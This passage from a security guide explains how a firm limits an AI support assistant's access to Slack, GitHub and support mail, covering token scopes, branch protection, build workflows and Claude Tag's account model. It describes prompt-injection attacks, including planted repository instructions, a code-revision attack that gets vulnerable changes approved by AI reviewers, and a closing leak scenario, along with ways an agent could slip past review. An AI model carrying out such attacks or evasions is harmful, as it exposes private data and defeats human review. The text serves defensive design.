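The firm adds the assistant to two public channels, one for the support team and one for the developers who fix customers' bugs. Everyone in either channel is allowed to read support mail. A third channel, also limited to staff who can read that mail, receives the weekly report through a webhook.

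| Permission | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Threads that mention the assistant, in two staff channels | Slack for the kinds of conversation, the harness for the list of channels and the thread |
| Replying | In the same thread, at most 1,500 characters and 100 posts a day | The harness, which chooses the destination |
| Weekly report | One staff channel | Slack, through the webhook |
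| Links and group mentions | Only links that the harness builds, and no group mentions | The harness, which also turns off previews |
| Shared channels | None | The harness, which checks for outside members before posting |
| Private channels, direct messages and search | No reading | Slack, because the token has no scope for them |
| Editing and deleting posts | None | The posting program, which has no function for either |
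| Invitations, joining channels and settings | None | Slack, because the token has no scope for them |

The assistant can now read 2 of the 80 channels instead of all of them, and it can post in 3. An error or a hidden instruction could still cause it to show a customer's details to colleagues who don't need them, or to post a false summary that an employee acts on. The harness enforces more of these limits than Slack does, so a flaw in the posting program could let the assistant send direct messages or edit its earlier posts. The assistant can't use its chat token to change a customer's account or the firm's code, but the people who read its posts can change both.

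## What should the agent be able to change in a code repository?

In the quick set-up, the support assistant holds the administrator's GitHub token and can change all 23 of the firm's repositories. It needs far less access to review proposed changes and suggest fixes for simple bugs. Limiting its access is easier here than in email or chat because developers already check each other's changes before they take effect, and the assistant's changes can go through the same review.

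### How a change reaches customers

The firm builds its product from the repository's main branch. To fix the export bug, a developer creates another branch, which starts as a copy of main, then edits the code there and pushes the edits to GitHub. The developer opens a pull request to show colleagues what would change. They comment and ask for corrections, and one of them eventually approves it. Someone then merges the branch, which adds its changes to main.

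GitHub can run an automated build whenever somebody pushes code or opens or merges a pull request. A file in the repository, called a workflow, contains the instructions for the build. One workflow might compile and test the code, and another might package the product and publish it. A workflow that publishes software needs secrets, such as the password for the download site.

Merging is usually the step that turns a suggested change into running software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that merged code at the company, which sells customer service software, reaches production in 12 minutes on average. At the invented firm, merged code waits until an employee starts the next release, but the review before the merge is still the last careful check.

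### Eight powers over a repository

The table lists actions an agent might take in a repository, roughly from least to most dangerous. The last column gives the permission a GitHub app (a program with its own identity on GitHub) needs for each action.

| Power | What could go wrong | App permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | The agent learns private code, and any passwords in it, and discloses them through another tool | Contents: read |
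| Comment on a pull request | It misleads a reviewer, or publishes private text in a public repository | Pull requests: write |
| Push to its own branch | Its code runs on the build machine, if builds start automatically | Contents: write |
| Open a pull request | A hurried reviewer accepts a harmful change | Pull requests: write |
| Approve | It supplies the approval that a harmful change needs | Pull requests: write |
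| Merge | A harmful change enters the product | Contents: write |
| Edit build workflows | It takes the secrets that builds use, or publishes altered software | Workflows: write, with Contents: write |
| Administer | It removes the rules that limit everyone, or deletes the repository | Administration: write |

Two of these permissions each grant several powers. An app that can comment on particular lines of a pull request can also submit an approval, and an app that can push to its own branch can also merge. To get the assistant it wants, the firm therefore needs to combine permissions with rules on the main branch and a harness that leaves out some functions.

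### Classic tokens, fine-grained tokens and apps

The kind of credential determines how many repositories these powers cover. GitHub offers three that an agent might use.

| Credential | Repositories | Permissions | Whose access it uses | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token | All that its owner can reach | Broad scopes, such as full control of repositories | A person's | Until an expiry date, if the owner sets one |
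| Fine-grained token | Those the owner selects | Read or write, set separately for each kind of data | A person's | Until an expiry date, if the owner sets one |
| App installation token | Those the harness names, out of those where the firm has installed the app | Read or write, set separately for each kind of data | The app's own | One hour |

A classic token can give access to more than the firm's own code. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that such a token covers every repository in the organisations its owner can access, as well as the owner's personal repositories. If the administrator also helps to maintain a charity's website, the support assistant could change that site too.

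People still use classic tokens partly because fine-grained tokens can't do everything. GitHub lists gaps such as working in several organisations at once and contributing to a public repository where the token's owner isn't a member. Neither of these matters to a firm that keeps all its repositories in one organisation. An app has similarly precise permissions, and GitHub (2022) points out that it doesn't depend on an employee who may leave.

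*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much unneeded access a broad token gives an agent. A coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's own tool server, using a classic token with the "repo" scope, can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access. Sixteen of those tools can write. To summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools there. At the invented firm, which has 23 repositories, the token allows about 920 combinations of tool and repository. The task needs two of them, and 368 of the others can change something.

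An attack of the kind Willison describes, published in May 2025, exploited this excess. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs planted an instruction in a public repository. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the instruction could lead an agent using the GitHub tool server to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent held one token for both private and public repositories, and nothing confined the agent to the repository its user had asked about.

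A fine-grained token with read access to that one repository would have prevented the attack, as Parkinson and colleagues note. They also explain why people don't use one. The user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and the task after that may involve another repository. Creating a token for each task is tedious, so people create one that covers everything. (The paper's own proposal is to charge agents for extra permissions from a limited budget.)

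An app removes much of the tedium, because the harness can request a new token for each session. When a developer asks for a review of a pull request, GitHub sends the harness the name of the repository, and the harness requests a token for that repository alone. A stranger's bug report in a public repository might still lead the model to look for private code, but GitHub would reject the request. The harness needs a long-lived private key to obtain these tokens. Anyone with that key could get a token for any repository where the firm has installed the app, so the key needs the same protection as the mail and chat tokens.

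### Rules on the main branch

GitHub enforces conditions on any change to a protected branch. The firm can protect main by requiring every change to come through a pull request with at least one approval. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors can't approve their own pull requests, so someone else has to accept any change the assistant writes.

In an example from OpenAI's guide to securing agents, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The repository contains a planted instruction to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. The agent can open a draft pull request but not merge it. If it follows the planted instruction, it wastes some time and produces a bad proposal, which has no effect on the product unless a reviewer accepts it.

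Requiring a single approval still leaves gaps. The assistant could open a harmless pull request, wait for a developer to approve it, and then push a different change to the same branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that prevents this by requiring someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest push. The firm can also name code owners for particular files and require their approval when those files change. This helps with login code, payment code and the workflow files, where a reviewer who doesn't know the code well could easily miss a problem.

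There is another gap when the developer who asked for a change also approves it. GitHub records the agent as the author, so the approval seems to come from a second person, although only one person has seen the code. For its own coding agent, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval. It can't do the same for the support assistant if the request arrived through Slack, because GitHub records only the app that opened the pull request. The firm can have its harness record who made the request and add a required check that blocks the merge until an employee other than the requester has approved it.

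None of these rules would restrict an assistant with the administrator's token, because an administrator can change them. The firm has to replace that token before it can rely on the rules.

### Builds that run before anyone approves

Developers want to know whether the tests pass before they spend time on a review, so builds often run on code that nobody has read. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) give a sample workflow that starts on every pull request to main. One step runs build.sh, a file from the repository, with administrator rights on the build machine, and the next step receives an API key.

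An agent that can only push to its own branch and open a pull request could edit build.sh. The build machine would then run the edited script, which could interfere with the step that receives the key. This wouldn't require changing the workflow file, and nobody would have to approve or merge the pull request. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 23.7% of the 447,238 workflows they examined could be triggered by a pull request and used code from the repository, which would let an attacker run arbitrary commands.

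Their study is also the source of the figure, cited by Parkinson and colleagues, that 99.8% of GitHub workflows were over-privileged. The study called a workflow over-privileged if it had permission to write to its repository as well as read it. GitHub granted this by default at the time, while its competitor GitLab did not for code on its own service, so the figure mostly shows that hardly anyone changed a default. Some workflows need to write, for example to record a new version number, and data from 2022 can't show how common the problem is today. But the danger applies to agents as much as to people, because whatever an agent puts into a build runs with the build's permissions.

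Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, a copy of the repository in their own account, and GitHub makes pull requests from forks read-only by default. This restriction doesn't apply to an agent that pushes to a branch inside the firm's repository, even if the agent is following instructions in a stranger's bug report.

At the invented firm, the test workflow should have read-only access and no secrets. The secrets for publishing belong in the release workflow, which an employee starts by hand from the main branch. If the assistant edits build.sh, the script's commands can then waste build time and falsify a test result, but they can't publish software. However, tests that need a password, for instance to reach a test database, have to wait until an employee has looked at the change.

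### The limits on GitHub's own coding agent

GitHub sells a coding agent as part of GitHub Copilot, which is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that leaked mail. When someone assigns the agent an issue, it writes code and opens a pull request. GitHub's *Application card* states that the agent can reach only the repository it is working in and can push to only one branch. It gets no build secrets except those the firm using it has set aside for it. A firewall limits its internet access by default.

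GitHub's page *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent* adds that the agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. It also can't run Git commands such as "push" directly, so GitHub's software pushes its changes. Similarly, a separate program saves the assistant's drafts in the support mailbox.

Builds don't run on the agent's changes until a person with write access allows them to. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that workflows can have access to sensitive secrets, and tells reviewers to look especially closely at changes to workflow files. The same page describes a setting that lets builds run without this approval. A firm annoyed by the extra click could use it without realizing that the approval step helps protect those secrets.

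GitHub also limits who can instruct the agent. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent responds only to users with write permission and ignores other people's comments. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that don't appear on the page, before the agent reads an issue. These measures help less when an employee assigns the agent a bug report that a stranger wrote, because the employee has write permission and the stranger's instructions may be in visible text. An employee who skims a long report before assigning it may miss a malicious paragraph near the end.

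Every change the agent makes carries a signature, the name of the person who started the task and a link to the session log. If a harmful change gets through, the firm can find out who asked for it and what the agent had read.

### Letting one job propose and another write

Some agents start automatically. A triage agent might run whenever someone files a bug report, then label the report and ask for missing details, without an employee choosing which reports it reads. GitHub's Agentic Workflows are meant for such agents. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary workflow shares one environment, where an agent could read keys and contact any address on the internet. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows assuming that the agent will misuse whatever it can reach.

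A run has the following steps:

1. A new bug report starts a job in which the agent can read the repository but has no permission to write.
2. The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine, with limited internet access. Separate programs hold the keys for the model and for GitHub and forward the agent's requests.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment, it submits a structured request. The system stores the request and changes nothing on GitHub.
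4. After the agent has finished, other programs check the stored requests. They discard any kind of action that the workflow's author didn't allow, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses.
5. Another job, which has write permission, carries out the requests that remain.

GitHub calls these requests safe outputs. In an example from GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent requests a new issue, and a job with permission to write issues creates it. Because of the delay in step 4, the agent is no longer running when the checks begin, so it can't see which request failed and retry it with different wording.

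Suppose a stranger files a bug report instructing the triage agent to publish the repository's keys in a comment and open 500 pull requests. The agent has no keys, and the checks would discard all but the permitted number of pull requests. But a false, ordinary comment such as "this bug is fixed in the latest release" would pass the checks, because no filter can detect that it is wrong.

A workflow's author can also bypass this arrangement by giving the agent direct write permission, which GitHub allows but treats as a separate matter of trust. The design is also still changing. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft in October, so a firm that uses it has to recheck its limits after updates, as with the Gmail connector.

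### Should an agent's approval count?

Before September 1, 2026, a firm that required approvals on GitHub could use Copilot's reviews only as advice. An administrator can now let Copilot's approval count towards the approvals required for a merge, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and an administrator can restrict it to certain files. A new push cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

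The argument for counting such approvals is that a careful program may well review code better than a tired employee. Intercom argues that people can't properly read all the code that agents now produce, and that many will click "approve" after a glance. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study which found that agents' code adds more redundancy than people's code, yet reviewers feel better about approving it.

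*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR first excludes some kinds of change, such as those to open-source code. A statistical model then scores the risk of the change, and a language model reads the code. The language model can accept a change only if it puts every part in a safe category, such as deleting unused code, and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify.

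Developers later reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues don't present this as a causal estimate, and much of the difference probably comes from which changes RADAR is allowed to handle. In one of their examples, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which leaves 40% among the other 90% of changes. By a rough calculation, a flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (0.6/0.1 divided by 0.4/0.9), before any difference in who reviews it.

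Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* makes a fairer comparison, because both groups consisted of low-risk changes. Vercel, a web-hosting company, let 671 of these changes skip human review and later reversed none. It reversed 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. The numbers are too small to show that skipping review is safer, but they suggest that human review added little for these changes. Vercel's upper estimate for the reversal rate without human review is 0.6%, or about four changes in 671.

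Intercom's agent approves over 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer, and it refuses large ones. The company reported no reversals in a pilot of more than 100 pull requests. It also reports that its teams reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. That comparison is between AI and human authors, so it is poor evidence about who should approve changes.

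All three companies were mostly measuring honest mistakes by their own staff and tools. An attacker's change might work for months while hiding a security flaw, and nobody reverses a change that seems to work. Gong (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tested this danger with an attacking program that submitted vulnerable code to an AI reviewer, read the reviewer's objections and revised the code, for up to five rounds. The reviewers often accepted fixes for the problems they had reported and missed vulnerabilities that remained.

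Compared with the best attack that relied on persuasive text or comments, the attack worked 2.5 times as often against a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5 times as often against one based on GPT-5.5. These ratios don't show how often it worked overall, since 12.5 times a very small rate may still be small. The reviewers could do harm without write access to the code, because they could read the change, explain its faults to the attacker and approve it. The setup lacked a decision by someone the attacker couldn't practise on. Developers have since improved on the models Gong tested, but a better reviewer would also give the attacker more precise feedback.

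Approval by an agent is weaker still when the same model wrote the code. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can automatically review pull requests opened by its own coding agent. A second reading by the same model can catch slips, but the model may misunderstand the same thing twice. A malicious instruction in the repository could also influence both the writer and the reviewer. OpenAI's maximum completed effect ends at the next independent decision, and approval by the same model hardly counts as one.

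In its application card, GitHub advises using Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. That is the right rule for the invented firm's public repositories, where strangers propose changes and can read the reviewer's comments. In the private repositories, the main reason to count the assistant's approvals would be a high volume of pull requests. If the firm's 12 developers merge 60 a week, each has to review about five, which they can do carefully, so the firm decides not to count the assistant's approvals. If the volume grows, it could start by counting them for documentation changes, where a mistake does little harm.

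An administrator also has to check that automated approvals don't count toward required approvals by accident. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that stops workflows from supplying a required approval, because users could otherwise have a workflow approve their own changes. At the time, GitHub allowed such approvals by default so that existing workflows would keep working.

### The support assistant's code permissions

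The firm creates an app for the assistant and installs it on nine repositories: the six private ones that contain the product and the three public ones. While the model works, the harness holds a token that can only read. When the model finishes, a separate program checks the comments or code the model proposed, obtains a token that can write to the same repository, and posts them. The program labels every review as a comment, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval.

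| Permission | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Nine of the 23, one per session | GitHub, because each token covers one repository |
| Commenting | On the pull request under review or one that an employee has linked to, at most 20 comments per session | The writing program |
| Proposing fixes | One new branch and one draft pull request per session, in private repositories only | The writing program |
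| Approving | None | The writing program, which can only post comments |
| Merging | None | The writing program, which has no function for it, and GitHub, which refuses any merge that no employee has approved |
| Approval of the assistant's fixes | An employee who didn't request the fix | A required check on the main branch |
| Test builds | Read-only access and no secrets | The workflow files |
| Workflow files and repository settings | No changes | GitHub, because the app has no permission for either |

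The assistant can now propose changes in six repositories, but it can't put those changes into the product by itself. If the writing program had a serious flaw, the assistant might be able to submit an approval for someone else's change, so the firm tests whether GitHub would count such an approval. A developer may also approve a fix that contains a mistake, as sometimes happens with colleagues' fixes. For private code, the main danger is disclosure. GitHub keeps the assistant from copying private code into a public repository, but the assistant could still disclose it in a Slack message or a draft email to a customer.

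## Should the agent have its own accounts or act as its user?

A support employee who can't open the firm's private code could ask the assistant in Slack how the product checks passwords. The assistant could read the code through its own GitHub app and post the answer. If the assistant used the employee's GitHub account instead, GitHub would refuse the request.

An agent has delegated access when it uses a person's account and permissions. It has a service identity when it uses its own account, with separate permissions and log entries. The firm can choose between them for each system.

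### How the two compare

| | Delegated access | Service identity |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the person can reach, within the scopes they approved | What an administrator has granted the agent's account |
| Attribution | The log may name only the person | The log names the agent, but may not show who asked |
| Revocation | One grant per person and system | One account per system |
| After the user logs off | The agent can use the person's access until the token expires or someone revokes it | The agent keeps its own access |
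| Several people directing the agent | Someone has to decide whose access applies | Everyone gets the same access |

Delegated access suits a personal assistant, because the agent can't open anything its user can't. But it can often open nearly everything its user can, as it could with the administrator's classic GitHub token. A service account starts with no access, and an administrator adds what the job needs. The account may still end up with more access than some of the people directing the agent have.

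Delegated access makes an agent's mistakes harder to trace and the agent slower to cut off. If all 50 employees connect it to mail, chat and code through their own accounts, the administrator must find and cancel up to 150 grants, compared with closing three accounts if the agent uses service identities.

When an employee signs out in the evening, the agent's token usually stays valid, so the agent can go on acting as the employee overnight. Anthropic's guide for security managers treats this as the troublesome case. Accountability is clear when a person is at the keyboard or when the agent has its own single-purpose account, but it becomes ambiguous when an agent uses someone's identity in systems that person isn't watching. Overnight work can also stop without warning if the employee leaves the company and an administrator closes the account.

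### Claude Tag's own accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that anyone there can direct and that can continue a task a colleague started.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not having the agent act as its user. The first is that agents increasingly work alone. The length of task they can reliably complete has doubled about every four months, and they now schedule work for times when the person who asked has logged off. The second is that agents work in shared channels. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no single person's permissions would be right throughout.

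Claude therefore posts in Slack as the Claude app and opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App. It uses other tools through service accounts that an administrator creates. The administrator sets baseline access for the whole Slack workspace and can add more for particular channels. For example, Claude might have a read-only key to the company's database in a general channel and a read-write key in the data team's private channel. Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity for all public channels.

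The model never holds these keys. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to most outside tools takes this route:

1. An employee tags Claude in a thread, and Claude starts work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains none of the keys.
2. Claude writes a request, such as a database query, and the sandbox sends it without a key.
3. A program called Agent Proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules and blocks the request if no rule allows it.
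4. If the destination has a key, the proxy fetches it from a separate store and attaches it.
5. The database runs the query under Claude's service account, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

GitHub requests go through a different proxy, which limits Claude to the repositories granted to that channel, but Claude may still be able to copy public ones.

A credential proxy like this keeps the key from leaking but does much less to prevent its misuse during the session. If a hidden instruction leads Claude to request every customer's address, and the rules allow queries to that database, the proxy attaches the key as usual.

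An administrator can restrict a key further, for instance by allowing requests that read data but not requests that delete it. But Anthropic points out that these restrictions control which functions of a service Claude can call, not which records those functions return. To keep Claude out of some Google Drive folders, the administrator has to share only the other folders with Claude's Google account.

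### When joining a channel grants access

With this design, a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, and Claude can do so if the channel's settings allow it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it a necessary step for agents that work on their own and for several people.

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls it a confused deputy problem. In Borah's example, a product manager gets Claude to roll back a software release, which the manager couldn't do alone. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, but the example follows from the access rule Anthropic itself describes.

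The security company Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (July 2026) contrasts the same rule with Slack's own GitHub integration, which uses each person's GitHub token and so shows people only what they could already see. With Claude Tag, adding someone to a channel lets them direct an agent that may have more access than they do. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that for a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". In most workspaces any employee can join a public channel, so an employee could gain use of a repository without anyone changing any settings on GitHub.

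Tenable, which has a partnership with Anthropic, reported its concerns on June 30. Anthropic replied the same day to clarify how access works, and later passed Tenable's feedback about the set-up process to its product team. The behaviour was intended, so customers have to manage it themselves. Tenable advises them to review a channel's members together with the access Claude has there, restrict invitations to sensitive channels, and use delegated access where the job allows it.

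An administrator can also give Claude the same access in every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as names that start with "inc-" for incidents. Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can then make it match the pattern or stop matching it. If Claude is already in a channel called "lunch" and someone renames it "inc-lunch", Claude gets the incident team's access in new threads there.

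Tenable notes one protective effect of shared access. People can't give Claude their own privileges, so if an administrator carelessly asks it to delete a database, Claude has only the access it would have for anyone else in the channel.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Enterprise customers can restrict by role who may direct Claude, and by default Claude doesn't work in channels with guests. These settings limit who can make requests, but they don't check whether the person asking could open a given file themselves.

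In June, Anthropic announced plans for such a check. Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allowed it. According to Anthropic's December documentation, what Claude can do still never depends on who asks, so for now administrators have to limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member is allowed.

Anthropic's advice on how much access to give an agent is mixed. Its June article reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start, but also suggests beginning in a few channels and adding access one grant at a time. The guide for security managers, published a month later, recommends least agency. This narrower approach seems better for a shared identity, because everyone who can direct the agent can use any access it is given.

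### Using one person's account in a shared channel

Claude can now use personal connectors, the links to mail, calendars and other tools that people add to their own Claude accounts, for tasks in a shared channel. As a result, an argument Anthropic made in June no longer strictly holds: that a shared channel could never give others a way into someone's private documents, because Claude used no personal credentials there. Anthropic's September documentation, *Personal connectors in channels*, describes the feature as available to a limited number of organisations. By December it was on for every organisation on the Team plan.

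Suppose an employee asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour on Thursday. According to Anthropic, Claude first sends a prompt that only the employee can see. If the employee chooses "Allow with review", Claude reads the calendar with the employee's permissions and shows the employee the result before posting it. If the employee chooses "Allow", Claude posts without review unless an automated check flags the content as sensitive.

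If a colleague asks the same question in the same thread, the agent can't use the first employee's calendar to answer. It can't use anyone's personal connectors for scheduled work either. These restrictions avoid the worst problems of delegated access, because the agent uses a person's account only for a task that person has just requested.

The result still goes to everyone in the channel. Anthropic warns that the automated check isn't a guarantee and doesn't consider whether the other members could have opened the same information. Other people's messages in the thread also reach the model while it works on the private data. Anthropic designed Claude to treat these messages as information and not as instructions, but this defence depends on the model's behaviour. Enterprise administrators can require review of every result, but no setting turns the feature off for a whole organisation,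 so they would have to disable the individual connector.

### What the intersection rule allows

Let A be the actions that the agent's own accounts allow, and U the actions that the requester's accounts allow. A service identity permits everything in A, and delegated access permits at most U. The intersection rule, which Anthropic plans to use, permits only the actions in both sets, A ∩ U.

Take a simplified version of the support assistant:

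- A = {read support mail, read product code, propose a fix}
- U for a support employee = {read support mail, delete support mail}
- U for a developer = {read support mail, read product code, propose a fix, read website code}

For the support employee, A ∩ U is {read support mail}. For the developer, it is the whole of A.

| Request | Delegated access, U | Service identity, A | Intersection, A ∩ U |
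|---|---|---|---|
| A support employee wants a summary of a complaint | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A support employee asks how the product checks passwords | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| A support employee wants a complaint deleted | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| A developer wants a fix for the export bug | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A developer asks about the website code | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
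| The weekly count of support requests starts on schedule | Refused, as nobody asked | Allowed | Refused, as nobody asked |

The rule stops the support employee from using the assistant's access to code, and it stops the assistant from using the employee's right to delete mail. But it also prevents the assistant from working unattended. When nobody has made a request, U is empty, so A ∩ U is empty too, whatever the assistant's own accounts allow.

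The support mailbox received 2,500 messages in 90 days, about 28 a day. A customer's message triggers each draft reply, without a request from an employee. Under a strict intersection rule, employees would have to request all 28 drafts each day. Counting the customer as the requester wouldn't help, because customers have no right to read the mailbox.

It is simpler to give each unattended job a short, fixed list of actions than to treat whoever set it up as its requester. The weekly count needs to read mail and post in one channel, so it can do only those two things. If the firm treated the support lead, who set up the count, as its requester, the job would run with the support lead's permissions and the assistant's, but it would fail when the support lead changed jobs.

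The rule also doesn't account for who will see the answer. If a developer who can read the product code asks about it in the support team's channel, the reply shows the code to people who aren't allowed to read it. Preventing this would require limiting the assistant to the intersection of A with the permissions of every member of the channel. Adding one member without access to code would then remove the assistant's access for everyone there, so an assistant in a busy channel would soon be able to do very little. The firm could instead keep answers about code in a channel for people who can already read it.

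Attackers can also get past the rule. Suppose a developer asks for a summary of a customer's message, and the message contains a hidden instruction to look up the login code. The developer and the assistant are both allowed to read that code, so the rule allows the lookup. The intersection limits what colleagues can get through the agent, but the software treats a stranger's instruction as part of the developer's request.

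### Recording the agent and the person

Applying the intersection rule or investigating a mistake requires identifying both the agent and the person it is working for. In its internal systems, Meta gives agents unique credentials, and their requests carry signed tokens that identify both the agent and the human user (Meta, 2026). A database can then block an agent from doing something the user is allowed to do, and its log can record which of them acted. Meta also forbids agents from creating new identities or raising their own privileges.

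This information can get lost when an agent asks another system to do something, because the final request may carry only the other system's name. Meta calls this identity laundering, whether or not anyone intended it, and has a test agent look for such routes around its restrictions. The invented firm has such a route in its incidents channel, where a workflow phones a developer whenever a post contains "outage". If the assistant's post triggered the call, the phone service's log would still name the workflow.

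Microsoft recommends that every agent have its own identity, a stated purpose and a named owner. It also recommends that logs record the agent, the permissions in force, the action, the resource and any user the agent acted for, plus an identifier that links entries across systems. Without these details, an investigator may know which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

Claude Tag covers part of this. Its actions appear under its own accounts in each service's log, and its pull requests link back to the Slack thread where the task began. Borah writes that Anthropic's log ties each task to a requester, but Anthropic's current documentation says there is no per-action log of every task and who requested it. For most tools, an investigator would have to match the time of an action to a Slack conversation. Enterprise customers can also read transcripts of Claude's sessions.

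### Keys that reach too far or last too long

A service identity limits an agent's access only if the account behind it has narrow permissions. Microsoft describes how those permissions tend to grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the agent is also expected to fix the problems it finds, and the team grants more access than necessary so that work can continue. Teams also use administrator roles to get a trial working and never replace them.

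A credential's name can be misleading about how much access it gives. Asana, a project-management service, offers service account tokens that cover the whole organisation, so Anthropic recommends buying Claude an ordinary seat and giving it access to selected projects. For PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff, Anthropic notes that a key created by an ordinary user inherits that user's permissions.

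Administrators can also make Claude's access too broad by connecting their own accounts. Tenable found that connections to services such as Google Drive reused the sign-in of the administrator who set them up, so everyone in the channel could direct an agent with that administrator's access. Anthropic's *Per-service connection guides* tells administrators to always connect a dedicated account and never a personal login. Administrators also have to check which channels a connection covers, because the first key they add for a service from the main list of connectors works in every channel as soon as they save it.

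Sharing a key between programs makes misuse harder to trace and stop. Suppose the firm's assistant and its nightly backup program use the same key for mail. The log can't show which of them opened a message. If the assistant misbehaves at 2 am, revoking the key also stops the backups, so the employee on call may hesitate to revoke it. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents makes revocation slow and incomplete, and advises firms to practise disabling an agent before they need to.

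Even a separate key may not stop working as soon as it is revoked. Deleting a set of credentials in Claude Tag revokes them in every channel that used them, but sessions already running may keep a revoked credential for a short time. A key with no expiry date is also a risk, because anyone who finds it in an old file years later can use it. Credentials that last only for one task reduce this risk.

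### Standards for agent identity

Companies solve these problems in their own ways, and official guidance is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper made up mostly of questions. It asks whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys.

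The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In October, Booth (2026) added a set of design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, part of a NIST blog series.

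Guidance on the tokens themselves is firmer. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for exchanging OAuth tokens in 2020, before agents of this kind existed. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which a service can't tell a program from the person it represents, from delegation, in which the token can name both. An agent that simply holds an employee's token is impersonating the employee in this sense. Since 2024, an IETF working group has been developing identities for programs that call services across several systems.

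The 2020 standard has a place for the agent's name, but a mail or chat service still has to read the name, record it and apply a rule based on it. The invented firm can't make Google or Slack do that, so its harness has to keep the record.

### The support assistant's identities

The firm's chat settings have the weakness that Tenable described. The assistant works in two public channels whose current members are all allowed to read support mail, but any of the 50 employees can join them. The firm makes both channels private and lets only the support lead and the head of development invite people. The assistant now needs Slack's scopes for reading private channels. These would also cover any other private channel that someone adds it to, so the harness's list of permitted channels becomes more important.

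| Work | Account the assistant uses | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to new mail | The support account | The assistant's, with no access to code |
| Weekly report | The support account, and a webhook for posting | The assistant's, with no access to code |
| Answering questions in chat | Its own Slack bot | The assistant's and the requester's |
| Reviewing code and proposing fixes | Its own GitHub app | The assistant's and the requester's |

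When somebody asks about code, the harness uses their Slack identifier to look up their GitHub username in a list. It then checks with GitHub whether that person can read the repository, and requests a token only if they can. A support employee who asks how the product checks passwords gets a refusal. A developer gets an answer, but only in the developers' channel, where every member can read the six private repositories that contain the product.

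Mail is the only system where the assistant shares an account with people, because employees send replies from the support address. Google's log may therefore not be enough to tell the assistant's actions from theirs. The harness records every message the assistant opens and every draft it saves, along with the requester's name, if there is one. The support lead becomes the assistant's named owner and keeps a list of its credentials, which no other program uses.

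These choices make the assistant less useful at night. If a customer reports a crash at 2 am, it can draft an acknowledgement and find similar complaints, but it can't look for the cause in the code until a developer asks it to in the morning.

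## What happens when an agent can use email, chat and code together?

The firm has limited the support assistant separately in each system. The assistant can read support mail but not send it, post in staff threads but not edit them, and propose code but not merge it. Together, these settings give a stranger a way to publish the firm's private conversations, even though each setting looks safe by itself.

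### How three safe permissions form a leak

A customer emails support about a crash. The message contains a hidden instruction to include the full internal discussion in any comment about the crash. In a private channel, two developers discuss the complaint, name the customer and mention a security flaw they haven't fixed. An outside programmer has opened a pull request in one of the firm's public repositories that might fix the crash. A developer posts a link to it in the thread and writes, "@assistant, would this solve the customer's problem? Please answer on the pull request."

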